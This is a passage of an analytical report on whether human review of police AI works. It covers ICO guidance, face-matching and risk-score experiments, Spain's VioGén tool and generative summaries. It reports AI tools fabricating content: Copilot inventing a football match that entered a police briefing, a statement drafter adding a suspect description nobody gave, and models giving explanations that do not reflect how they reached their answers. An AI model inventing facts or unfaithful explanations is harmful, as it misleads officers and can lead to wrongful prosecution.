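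This exemption makes sense for covert investigations, which could be ruined if suspects were told about automated decisions. But it excludes the person most likely to notice a mistake. A man who never learns that software singled him out cannot point out that it confused him with his brother, and the officer reconsidering the case may have no information that the software lacked.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, is still updating its advice, and its police page, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, still states the old rule. The page says human intervention requires someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision" to carefully analyse all the available input and output data. It also says that adverse decisions by automated means alone are rare in law enforcement, which is true only if the officers who now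 approve outputs are meaningfully involved.

More detail appears in the draft guidance that the ICO published on 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) ("ADM" stands for automated decision-making). The draft is about the general UK regime, not the police one, but the two use the same definition of a solely automated decision. It expects the human to:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
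- be able to influence the outcome;
- have discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants human involvement in every decision, so spot checks do not cover the cases that nobody checks. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. A system that applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, is not making its own decision. This fits the earlier argument about speed cameras, but it would not apply to a police force that set a cut-off for a risk score, because the software still evaluates each person to produce the score.

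The consultation closed on 29 May 2026. Regulations that came into force that month also oblige the ICO to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. In *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026), Burges Salmon expected the code by the end of the year. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on these subjects as forthcoming. The ICO has reason to hurry, because its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

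### Two hundred cases in a shift

Suppose software scores everyone on a police force's list of repeat offenders and flags 200 of them for unannounced home visits, which are frequent and intrusive enough to count as a significant adverse effect. An officer has to confirm each flag before the visits start. If she reviews them all in one eight-hour shift without a break, she has 2.4 minutes for each case.

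Each person's file is about 3,000 words long. At 250 words a minute, reading one takes 12 minutes, so reading all 200 would take 40 hours, or five shifts. The table applies the ICO's draft criteria to different versions of her job, assuming she has the necessary training.

| Time per case | What she sees | Can she reject a flag? | Does her review count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | Name and score | No | No |
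| 12 minutes | Name and score | Yes | No, because she has nothing to test the score against |
| 2.4 minutes | Full file | Yes | Probably not, unless one simple fact settles the case |
| 12 minutes | Full file and main reasons for the score | No | No, because her view changes nothing |
| 12 minutes | Full file and main reasons for the score | Yes | Yes, if she actually weighs them |

No law sets a minimum time for a review, and a short one is sometimes enough. If a man's file opens with a note that he has moved to Canada, the reviewer can reject the software's flag in ten seconds. Confirming that another man is likely to reoffend takes longer, because she has to look for reasons the software might be wrong about him.

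She might divide her eight hours unevenly, spending one minute on each of 180 cases and 15 minutes on each of the other 20. The force could not then claim that she had reviewed the list as a whole, because the test applies to each decision. Her involvement would count for the 20 and probably not for most of the 180.

Authority is harder to judge from outside. The software may have a "reject" button, but if her sergeant demands a written explanation for every rejection and none for a confirmation, she will learn to confirm. The ICO's draft requires discretion as well as authority, and a court could find that she had little discretion. If rejections instead went to a sergeant who read the file and could change the result, the sergeant's involvement might count even if hers did not.

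If she confirms all 200, that is a warning sign but not proof, since the software may have been right every time. How strong a sign it is depends on how often the flags are wrong. At the error rate in the passenger-data case, a careful reviewer would reject about 167 of the 200. The pattern would matter more under *SCHUFA*, because a score that people follow in almost every case may itself be the decision. But *SCHUFA* is a 2023 CJEU ruling that UK courts do not have to follow, and the UK now has its own definition.

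Now suppose the visits begin in the morning and she reviews the flags that evening. The original decisions were solely automated, however thorough her review is. In the UK, that review could still serve as the reconsideration that the exemption requires, provided the force had a valid reason for withholding the usual safeguards.

If the review fails the test, a force in England could lawfully continue the visits by providing the four safeguards, as long as it used no sensitive data. In an EU country, the same visits would be illegal unless a law authorised the automated decision. Either force should keep evidence of what its reviewer did, and the ICO's draft recommends a record. The ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025) explains that the Act removes the duty to log why staff accessed or disclosed personal information in automated systems, so less of this evidence will be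 kept by default.

### Decisions in several stages

The example assumes a single decision, which she either makes or leaves to the software. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale questioned this assumption in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), a paper about Article 22 of the GDPR. Many real processes combine automatic and manual steps, and the law does not specify which of them is "the decision".

Suppose a police force starts with 5,000 people. Software drops 4,000 whose records are old, scores the remaining 1,000 and flags 200. An officer confirms 60, and another team chooses which of them to visit first. The decision to visit a particular man could be the score, the flag, the officer's confirmation or the team's choice. If only the last step counts in law, every case involves a human decision, however little the team knew about the earlier steps.

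Binns and Veale also describe how a process can have plenty of human input on average but none for some people. The force might send the officer only the borderline scores and automatically confirm the 20 highest. Even if she reviewed the other 180 perfectly, the decisions about those 20 people would still be solely automated.

An early step can also rule out a result before any person is involved. If the visits came with help in finding housing or drug treatment, the 4,000 people whom the software dropped lost the chance to get that help, much like the victims whose reports nobody opens. It is also unclear whether a step is significant because of what it could do to people or only because of what it did. The software treated all 200 flagged people the same way, but the flag led to a visit for 60 and to nothing for the other 140. Binns and Veale doubted that courts and regulators could produce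 clear and consistent answers for many realistic systems.

Later law has resolved some of this. *SCHUFA* allows a court to treat an earlier score, rather than the final step, as the decision. The ICO's draft defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion or outcome that may influence later action, so a single process can contain several decisions. If an organisation cannot reliably tell which people will be significantly affected, the draft advises it to apply the safeguards to everyone. For the 200, that would mean treating every flag as significant, including the 140 that the officer later rejected.

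The "draws strongly" test helps less when several tools each have a modest influence. One might estimate the risk of reoffending, another the risk of violence and a third the chance that the person is at home. An officer could depart from each tool's score fairly often and still visit almost everyone whom all three rank highly. The three scores together would then largely determine whom she visits, even though no single score would.

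## How well people check scores and face matches

A reviewer can meet every legal test for meaningful involvement and still miss most of a system's mistakes. Researchers measure how many mistakes people catch by showing them some outputs that are deliberately wrong. Most of these experiments test members of the public, and few test police officers. Nearly all concern narrow tools, which do one defined task such as comparing faces.

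Reviewers can err by accepting a wrong output or rejecting a correct one. The first error has received more attention, as part of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Rejecting correct outputs matters just as much for the final result. A person using a tool may do better than the person alone but worse than the tool alone.

### Faces that come with an answer

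*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) describes an experiment with 376 volunteers in Maryland in May 2019. Each volunteer received a paper booklet with 12 pairs of similar-looking faces and rated how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which half of them believed came from a computer and half from another human. In fact, each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half. The researchers dropped 33 people who had failed an easy check with celebrity faces.

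| Label on the pair | Correct overall | Different people judged the same | Same person recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 73% | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 75% | 17% | 66% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, partly because the study was designed so that the labels were right only half the time. The help they gave on some pairs cancelled the harm they did on others.

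Howard and his co-authors also tested why the labels had an effect. An earlier team had suggested that a label draws attention away from the faces, which should make people worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. Howard's team measured that ability separately from how much likeness a person requires before answering "same". They found no measurable change in the ability, but the required likeness changed enough to turn "I am not sure" into "I am somewhat certain this is the same person" on some pairs. This suggests that telling reviewers to look harder would not solve the problem, because the volunteers were apparently looking hard enough already.

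An officer who reviews live facial recognition alerts is always in the "same person" condition, because the software shows her only the pairs it matched. Volunteers in that condition accepted a quarter of the false matches. The officer could accept fewer, because she can watch the person flagged walk and can talk to him. She could also accept more, because real software tends to confuse people who look alike, as it did with Shaun Thompson and his brother, and humans also find those pairs hard to tell apart.

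Retrospective searches pose a further difficulty because the software often returns a list of candidates. In a 2015 experiment cited by Howard and his co-authors, people compared a face with eight candidates that an algorithm had picked, and fewer than 70% of their answers were correct. Poor images probably make reviewers rely on the software more. Barragan, Howard and colleagues found that an algorithm's answer swayed people more when the faces were masked (*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, 2022).

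### Worse together than the software alone

The labels in the Maryland booklet were no better than chance, whereas modern face matching software is usually right. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested 129 American residents with a simulated system that was right on 72 of 78 pairs (92.3%). They told the participants this figure in advance. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. The participants gave an answer, saw the system's answer and then gave a final one.

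Participants' accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% after they saw the system's answer, but they would have scored 92.3% by copying it every time. An average participant still got about 16 of the 78 pairs wrong, while the system got six wrong. So at least ten of the participant's mistakes were on pairs where the system had given the correct answer.

On the six pairs that the system got wrong, people did worse after seeing its answer than before. Their confidence in their first answer affected whether they switched to the system's, but whether the system was right hardly mattered. When they had only guessed, they switched in 30% of trials where the system was right and 33% where it was wrong. When they had been "definitely" sure, they switched in 6.7% of trials in both cases. Their confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy, since about a quarter of their "definite" first answers were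 wrong.

The experiment removed the photographs before showing the system's answer, so participants could not look again. In this respect it was harder than most police work, because an officer in a control van would naturally recheck the images. The experiment also used members of the public. That may matter less than it seems, because Hua and her co-authors cite several studies in which people who match faces for a living did no better than novices. Specialist facial examiners, however, did reliably better. A force that assigns alerts to whoever is on shift therefore cannot count on experience to make up for a lack of selection and training.

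People still make mistakes even when the software makes none. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave two groups of Londoners, 54 and 56 people, the real output of software that was right on all 160 pairs of faces, and told them it had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs. Nobody scored 100%. Participants' general trust in AI, measured by a questionnaire, did not predict how well they used the software.

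One likely reason is that the software measures likeness differently from the way people judge it. When another 111 people rated how similar the faces were, their ratings agreed closely with each other but only moderately with the software's scores. A correct match will therefore sometimes look wrong to a reviewer, and she has no way of knowing that she should defer to the software in that case.

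### Advice that fits what people already think

Risk scores raise a different problem from face matches because the reviewer usually has nothing like a pair of photographs to compare, so she has to weigh the score against her own impression of the case. In *"Just like I thought"*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave serving Dutch police officers a realistic mock predictive policing system, and varied whether its recommendation agreed with the officer's intuitive judgement and whether it came with an explanation. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched what they already thought.

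If officers judge the software's advice for themselves instead of obeying it blindly, those with good instincts would reject advice that was plainly wrong. But their review will not catch a mistaken belief that they share with the software, for instance about which streets are dangerous. And if the software is right and the officer is prejudiced, the officer will tend to ignore the correction. A fairer tool may therefore do less to make policing fair than its designers hope.

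Selective adherence means following a machine's advice mainly when it fits one's existing beliefs. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for selective adherence and automation bias in three Dutch experiments, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. To test for automation bias, they compared people who received a prediction from an algorithm with people who received an equivalent prediction from a human expert. They found no sign of automation bias among 605 participants in the first experiment, 904 in the second or 1,345 civil servants in the third.

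Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found mixed evidence of selective adherence. In their second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment did not find this pattern among civil servants, who took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but researchers cannot repeat the experiment without the scandal's influence, and civil servants may differ from the general public in other ways.

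The null results on automation bias show that an algorithm's advice influenced people no more than a human expert's did, but not how much either influenced them. The Maryland volunteers were more likely to distrust other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's, yet labels from the two sources swayed them almost equally. If a police force found that its officers deferred to software no more than to a colleague, it would learn little about how well they review the software's output.

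Automation bias looks stronger in other studies. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 study of electronic prescribing in which wrong advice from the system raised prescribing errors by 56.9%. It also cites a 2019 experiment that found selective adherence in a task close to police work, with people more inclined to accept a high risk score for a black defendant and a low one for a white defendant.

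Human reviewers may fail to stop even a system's worst errors. In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), a study that was not about policing, people could adjust a system's estimates of how others had performed. They adjusted 60% of the estimates with the largest errors, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors, and they made smaller changes to the worst estimates when they did adjust them. The reviewers had no independent knowledge of the right answer, so large errors looked no more suspicious than small ones. An officer who sees a risk score without the file behind it is in much the same position.

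### VioGén and the 95% figure

Since July 2007, Spanish police have used a risk tool called VioGén to protect women from violent partners or former partners. By January 2025, officers had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments covering over 831,500 women, according to the Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). An officer fills in a form about the violence, the aggressor and the woman's circumstances. A formula turns the answers into a risk level, and the level determines how much protection she receives. Officers can raise the level by hand.

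Officers seldom check the scores. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases, and concludes that the algorithm is in effect making the decision. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the figure to a 2014 study, and The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that Eticas had limited data. Officials were still giving a figure of about 95% in 2024, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), reprinted from the New York Times. Either officers' behaviour hardly changed in ten years or people have kept repeating the same estimate.

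Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't prove poor review, just as confirming all 200 home visits didn't. Suppose the formula scores 1,000 women and officers raise 50 of the scores. If those 50 were the only ones that were too low, the review was perfect. If 200 were too low, the officers missed at least 150 women who needed more protection. Officers kept 95% of the scores in both cases, so someone has to find out how many of the unchanged scores were wrong to tell the cases apart.

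The way VioGén works also pushes the figure up. The officer who can overrule the score has already answered the questions that produced it, so the score already reflects much of her judgement. And since she can only raise the score, any score she thinks is too high counts as accepted.

A similar figure comes from RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Agudo and her co-authors report that officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. A high-risk rating can still be reasonable if most people who receive it never reoffend, provided that they reoffend more often than others. Agreeing is also less work, because an official who changes a rating needs a second person to validate the change.

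The women's later outcomes are better evidence about VioGén. The Star's article reports that 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk later reported further harm. Since 2007, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women who had been assessed. A judicial review of 98 of those killings found that 55 of the women had a negligible or low score.

Those 55 deaths are 56% of the killings reviewed, but most women in the system have low scores. In the region of Navarre in February 2025, 1,572 of 1,956 active cases, or 80%, were in the two lowest levels (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025). If the rest of Spain was similar, low-scored women made up a smaller share of the women killed than of the women in the system, so the scores did carry some information. This comparison is rough because it sets one region's open cases against national killings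 over many years. Police also guard high-risk women more closely, which may prevent some of the deaths that would have shown those scores to be right.

As far as these accounts go, nobody has published how many of the 55 scores an attentive officer would have raised. The review failed if the warning signs were on file, but neither the formula nor the officer had much chance of identifying the risk if the woman had told nobody about the worst of the violence.

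### What VioGén's 2025 version changed

A new platform, VioGén 2, came into use in October 2024. Its new protocol, set out in the Interior Ministry's instruction, took effect at the end of June 2025. The forms have new indicators, the formula has been recalibrated, and the platform draws on more databases, including prison and court records.

The protocol also drops the lowest level, "no apreciado" (no risk detected). The Interior Ministry acknowledges that the name did not fit some cases, in which the women later suffered serious assaults. Cases that would have received that label now start at "low". If labels affect judgements of risk as they affect judgements of faces, the new name may make officers slightly more wary, though the ministry gives no evidence on this.

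The officer now has an explicit duty to supervise the result and make the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system. However, she can still only raise the level, and only because of signs that the form's indicators do not reflect. If she thinks the formula gives too little weight to a death threat she has already recorded on the form, she has no clear grounds under the protocol for changing the result.

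There is a good case for letting officers raise the score but not lower it. Hua's participants overruled many correct answers, and an officer who wrongly lowered a score could leave a woman unprotected. Under the Spanish rule, a mistaken override wastes police time instead. The drawback is that officers can't correct a score that is too high, so avoiding such scores depends almost entirely on the form and the formula.

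The protocol emphasizes getting the answers right more than overriding the score. Officers must fill in the form themselves and never leave it to the victim, and they should check her account against witnesses, documents and other sources. They should leave as few answers as possible at "not known", and they have up to 72 hours to complete the final version. Careful answers may do more good than a second look at the score, because a formula cannot account for a threat that nobody has recorded.

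In December 2026 the caretaker interior minister announced new indicators, such as digital harassment and economic control (RTVE, *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"*, 2026). *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the ministry drew on dozens of murders and attempted murders, and that the next government will have to put the new protocol into practice.

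### When the tool is nearly always right

The Spanish figures at least describe a review that officers can carry out. PROBabLE Futures interviewed police officers, officials, lawyers, watchdogs and suppliers between May 2025 and January 2026, and found that human review in England and Wales often exists in name only. Northumbria University describes the result as "a false sense of assurance". The interviews can show that people in the system doubt human review, but not how many errors it misses.

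The team also warns that people may stop checking a tool as it approaches perfect accuracy, and so miss its rare errors. Experiments on face matching make this plausible. Mueller and her co-authors describe earlier work in which people missed about 25% of mismatched faces when half of all pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. In London in 2024, 2.1% of facial recognition alerts were false, so the officers who review alerts see an even smaller share of mismatches.

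Invented numbers show what this does to the total. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs.

| | Older tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Errors made | 500 | 50 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 70% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 350 | 10 |
| Errors left | 150 | 40 |

The better tool leaves far fewer people with a wrong result, even though reviewers catch a much smaller share of the errors. A police force that looked only at the catch rate might wrongly conclude that it should return to the older tool.

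Reviewing the better tool's outputs achieves very little. At two minutes each, checking 10,000 outputs takes about 333 hours. That is just under an hour of work for each error caught with the older tool, and 33 hours with the better one. The chance that a reviewer will notice that someone has been wrongly flagged falls from 70% with the older tool to 20% with the better one. The person flagged is also likely to find it harder to persuade anyone of the mistake afterwards, because people know the tool is nearly always right.

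The table leaves out correct outputs that reviewers reject. Of the better tool's 10,000 outputs, 9,950 are correct. If reviewers wrongly overrule 1% of those, they add about 100 errors while removing 10, and the force ends up with about 140 errors instead of 50 with no review. Hua's results suggest that reviewers could make this mistake at least that often with difficult faces.

Counting errors this way treats them all alike, but their consequences differ. An officer may miss a wanted man by wrongly dismissing an alert, or handcuff an innocent one by wrongly accepting it. A force might reasonably keep a review that increases total errors if it prevents enough wrongly accepted alerts, but it would have to measure both kinds of error to know.

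Linking tools makes the reviewer's task harder. The PROBabLE Futures team points out that each tool in a chain can inherit errors from the one before. If one tool transcribes a call and another scores the caller's risk from the transcript, an officer who sees only the score cannot tell that the first tool transcribed a name incorrectly.

### Changes that helped reviewers, and changes that did not

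In experiments, showing reviewers a similarity score and warning them about errors each improved some part of their judgement. Explanations and extra viewing time helped little, and the evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have people make their own judgement before seeing the system's result.

One of Mueller's two groups saw only the software's verdict, "match" or "mismatch". The other saw its similarity score for the two faces, on a scale where 0.5 was the threshold. Both groups improved equally at telling faces apart, but the group that saw only the verdict became more likely to answer "match" and so missed more impostors. The other group grew more confident when the score was far from the threshold and stayed cautious when it was close. The groups took part in separate, consecutive experiments, so the comparison is a little weaker than one with random assignment. Still, showing the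 score would cost a police force almost nothing.

Police investigators also seem to want tools to show when a result is uncertain. Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, interviewed 12 of them at a British agency, and one said he would prefer this. The investigators also asked for reports explaining the output, but in the Dutch police experiment, explanations had no effect on officers' trust in the recommendations. Explanations may have other uses, such as helping a defence lawyer challenge a result, but a force should not assume that they will make its officers better at spotting errors.

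The evidence that warnings help is recent and comes from outside policing. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that a warning reduced the bias people picked up from a faulty system in a simulated medical task. The participants were not medical experts. Officers who see the same warning on every shift may also stop reading it.

Before they saw the system's answer, Hua's participants were more accurate when they had longer to view the faces. After they saw it, the difference nearly disappeared, with final accuracy of 77.6% at two seconds and 79.8% at ten. Longer viewing also seemed to help people resist the system's errors, but there were only two errors in each time condition and the difference was not statistically significant. Time may still matter for most risk scores, where there is a file to read.

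Having people judge a case before they see the AI's answer is the most appealing of these changes, because it seems to ensure that they think about the case. Agudo and her co-authors tested it with criminal cases in which witness statements pointed to guilt or innocence. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged three defendants with help from a fictitious AI that was wrong about the last one. Half gave their own verdict before seeing the AI's assessment, while the other half saw the assessment first and had to confirm or change it, as officials do with RisCanvi.

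On the case that the AI got wrong, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment gave the correct verdict, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first. Most of this benefit was lost when the people who had judged first saw the assessment and then confirmed or changed their verdicts, after which only 43.2% were correct. In the other group, 34.2% were correct at that step, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

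Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's wrong answer, while 58 gave the correct one. The remaining 67 chose "medium" probability of guilt, although the statements clearly supported one answer. A force that counted only how often its officers endorse wrong outputs would miss this effect. For example, an officer who thinks a man is harmless might see a high score and settle on "medium". The officer has not followed the software, but the man may still get a police visit.

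The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of them with wrong AI assessments. Judging first again produced better independent verdicts. But with the AI's assessment on the screen, 31.3% of those who had judged first decided all three of those cases correctly, compared with 29.5% of the others. Judging first helped more in two earlier experiments that Agudo and her co-authors cite. In one, on defendants awaiting trial, people who judged both before and after seeing the algorithm's assessment were the most accurate. In the other, on the ingredients of meals, those who judged first were less likely to follow a wrong answer. So judging first probably helps in some tasks, but it does not reliably protect the final decision from the AI's errors.

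A person's independent verdict is still worth having if somebody uses it before the AI's output can change it. Agudo and her co-authors propose that the person decides first, the AI gives a second opinion and a third party resolves any disagreement. Research on face matching supports keeping the judgements separate. Howard's and Hua's papers both cite studies in which combining separate human and software judgements gave better results, and Hua's paper says the combination did better than either one alone.

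In a retrospective search, an examiner could record a judgement on whether the two photographs match before seeing the software's score, and a colleague could settle any disagreement between the judgement and the score. This is much harder with a live alert, because the alert is what prompts the officer to look at the person.

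## Checking text written by generative AI

An officer who approves a page of generated text may be approving dozens of statements at once, along with choices about what to leave out, whereas a risk score is one number that she can weigh against what she knows about the case.

Suppose a woman tells an officer that her former partner came to her door drunk, that she shouted at him, and that he strangled her two years ago. An AI summary could wrongly add that he was carrying a knife. The officer can find that mistake by looking for the knife in the transcript. The summary could also omit the strangling, which the officer will notice only by reading the transcript or remembering the interview. Or it could get every fact right but call the woman "aggressive" when the AI would have called someone else "distressed". Somebody can detect that pattern only by comparing many summaries.

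### An argument that the review cannot work

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that human review of such text cannot deliver what police forces expect of it. They are researchers at the University of Leeds, and their subject is general-purpose AI, the kind of language model behind most generative tools. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

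1. With a narrow tool, the reviewer contributes something the tool lacks, mainly knowledge of the wider context. She does not have to check its workings.
2. With a summary or a written assessment, the software does the reviewer's own analytical work.
3. To find an error in that work, she must already know the correct analysis or derive it herself.
4. If she already knows it, the software has added nothing. If she has to derive it, she repeats the work that the software was supposed to save.
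5. So a force can have the time saving only to the extent that it gives up real review.

They conclude that a human in the loop is an "incoherent" safeguard for this kind of task if the police force also expects the full saving.

The first premise makes narrow tools look better than they are, since people in the face-matching experiments often accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, although researchers could at least measure how often that happened. The third premise is true of omissions but much less true of additions. For example, if the generated text adds a knife, an officer does not need a complete analysis of the interview to discover that nobody mentioned one.

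The fourth premise leaves out the time it takes to write down what an officer already knows. An officer who has just spent an hour with a witness may know exactly what the statement should contain and still need another hour to type it. Even an officer who was not there only has to read the source material to check an AI draft, which saves the time of writing one.

In an invented but realistic example, an hour's interview produces a transcript of about 9,000 words, which takes 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Writing a 500-word summary takes another 24 minutes. The AI's summary contains 20 factual statements, each linked to a passage in the transcript.

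| What the officer does | Time | Can she find additions? | Can she find omissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the transcript and writes the summary herself | 60 minutes | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Reads the transcript, then checks the AI's summary | 42 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Follows all 20 links, at 30 seconds each | 10 minutes | Yes | No |
| Reads only the AI's summary | 2 minutes | Only implausible ones | No |

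Full checking still saves 18 minutes in this example, so the argument fails in its strict form. But Relins and Birks are right about the direction of the pressure on officers. A force that bought the tool expecting to save 58 minutes per interview will save less than a third of that, and its officers will be under pressure to use the quicker checks further down the table.

*Human oversight of police AI* also argues that text is harder to doubt than a number, because a score looks like something to evaluate, while a fluent paragraph reads like a message from a colleague. Asking the software to explain its output may not help. The paper cites research in which models generated explanations that did not reflect what had produced their answers. It also cites a study of 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, in which the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.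 That study was about political persuasion, and nobody tunes interview summaries to persuade, so it is weaker evidence about police work than the paper suggests.

### Links, spot checks and easier tasks

Links to source passages are the easiest improvement in the table to make. Some tools go further and draw their answers from a chosen set of documents, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Calder and colleagues explain that this reduces fabrication but doesn't eliminate it, because the system can retrieve the wrong document or misstate the right one. Links also help only if somebody follows them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. An officer who sees links could therefore do the two-minute check and believe it was as thorough as the ten-minute one.

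Spot checks let a force review a few summaries properly instead of all of them badly. They can also be used to estimate how often the tool makes serious errors, but confirming that such errors are rare takes many checks. If staff check 100 randomly chosen summaries in full and find no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at a 95% confidence level. A force that produces 10,000 summaries a year could then have up to 300 with serious errors. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 checks without a single serious error, or 2,100 hours at 42 minutes each.

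Staff can check the facts in a summary against the recording, such as whether the witness mentioned a knife. Whether the summary gave the strangling enough prominence is a matter of judgement, and Calder and her co-authors point out that even people who attended the same meeting may disagree about a summary of it. Relins and Birks would say that nobody has agreed what a correct summary is, but that goes too far, because the factual details can be checked. They would rightly add that a new version of the model may behave differently from the one that staff checked, so a force has to keep sampling.

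Spot checks are useful for deciding whether to use a tool for a task, but they leave most summaries unread, so they are a poor substitute for review when somebody could go to prison.

Some tasks avoid much of the difficulty because checking the output takes far less work than producing it by hand. An officer who asks for every video frame showing a person on a bicycle can reject a wrong frame at a glance. Calder and her co-authors argue that missed frames may not matter much here, because searching the footage by hand might take weeks and the realistic alternative was no search at all. That is fair as long as everyone remembers that the search may have missed frames. An officer who later writes that no footage shows the suspect cycling home is using an incomplete search as evidence against the suspect.

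Software can also list the elements of an offence that a witness statement has not yet covered. The officer can check the list against the statement in a few minutes, and if an entry is wrong, she asks one unnecessary question. The list may also miss an element, so she can compare it with a standard checklist for the offence.

### A football match that never happened

Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group barred fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa on 6 November 2025, citing safety concerns based on police advice. Sky News' *Derbyshire police officer investigated for using AI to 'create evidence'* (2026) recounts that this advice referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that AI had made up. The false statement came from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant.

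The chief constable of West Midlands Police, Craig Guildford, later wrote in a letter that the false result came from Copilot. Calder and her co-authors quote the letter, in which he said the force had understood that the match "had only been identified through the use of Google". He stepped down in January 2026, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure*.

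In an update on its investigation on 26 August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) alleged that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It also alleged that a senior officer who led much of the work on the briefing did not make sure it was accurate, and that Guildford did not scrutinise it closely enough. All three have received notices of possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers are under investigation for possible misconduct. The IOPC has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

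This is not a good example of Relins and Birks' third premise, because anyone could have found the error in a minute by looking up West Ham's public results, without repeating the intelligence work. But an intelligence briefing may contain a hundred equally plausible details, and a senior officer who believes that a colleague found them in the ordinary way has little reason to check this one.

The briefing also had problems besides the false match. The IOPC alleges that it gave an unbalanced view of the risk Maccabi fans posed compared with the risk they faced. Correcting the fixture list would not have fixed that, and it is not clear that the group would have decided differently without the West Ham reference.

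The case better supports another of Relins and Birks' claims, that nobody can tell in advance which uses are high-stakes. A web search about old football matches looks like routine office work, but this one became high-stakes once its result entered a document that other people would use to restrict the movements of thousands of fans. A rule that requires careful review only for "high-stakes" AI would probably have missed the search, the stage at which checking was easiest.

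### How one phrase could lead to a charge

Hertfordshire Constabulary tested a tool called ADA that turned interviews into draft witness statements. Calder and her co-authors discuss an evaluation which found that one draft included the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described the woman in the interview.

The evaluation does not trace that phrase into a prosecution, but such a phrase could affect one. For example, a man might tell police that a woman grabbed his bag from behind and ran. Ten minutes later, officers might stop a brown-haired woman of average height two streets away who does not have the bag.

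1. The software drafts the man's statement and adds the description.
2. The interviewing officer reads the draft. She has seen the woman in custody, so the description fits what she already believes and nothing looks odd.
3. The man reads it too. He is shaken and wants to go home, the description sounds reasonable, and he signs.
4. A prosecutor asks whether there is enough admissible and reliable evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction. Without the phrase, the case is that a woman was nearby. With it, the victim appears to have described her independently.
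5. The prosecutor authorises a charge, and the woman's lawyer, who reads the same statement, gives her a gloomier view of her chances and perhaps advises a guilty plea.

A careful prosecutor might still refuse to charge, because the description fits a large share of women in any town. The phrase matters most in a borderline case, where a small addition can change the decision.

If the case goes to trial and the man testifies that he never saw the thief's hair, the defence can point out that this contradicts his signed statement. The jury or magistrates may then stop believing the parts of his account that were true. The same invented phrase can therefore lead to a wrongful prosecution or ruin one that should have succeeded.

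Catching a mistake in an AI draft before it is signed is much better than catching it afterwards, but the mistake can still cause problems. Calder and her co-authors say the police should list the faulty draft on the schedule of unused material, where the defence can see what else the police hold. A defence lawyer could then suggest that the witness first gave a different account. To answer that, the prosecution would need a recording of the interview and a record of what the software did.

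The officer and the victim both attended the interview, so the text should be easy for them to check, but they would be relying on memory, which could be wrong. Searching the recording for any mention of hair or height would take a few minutes and would not depend on how tired they were.

### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

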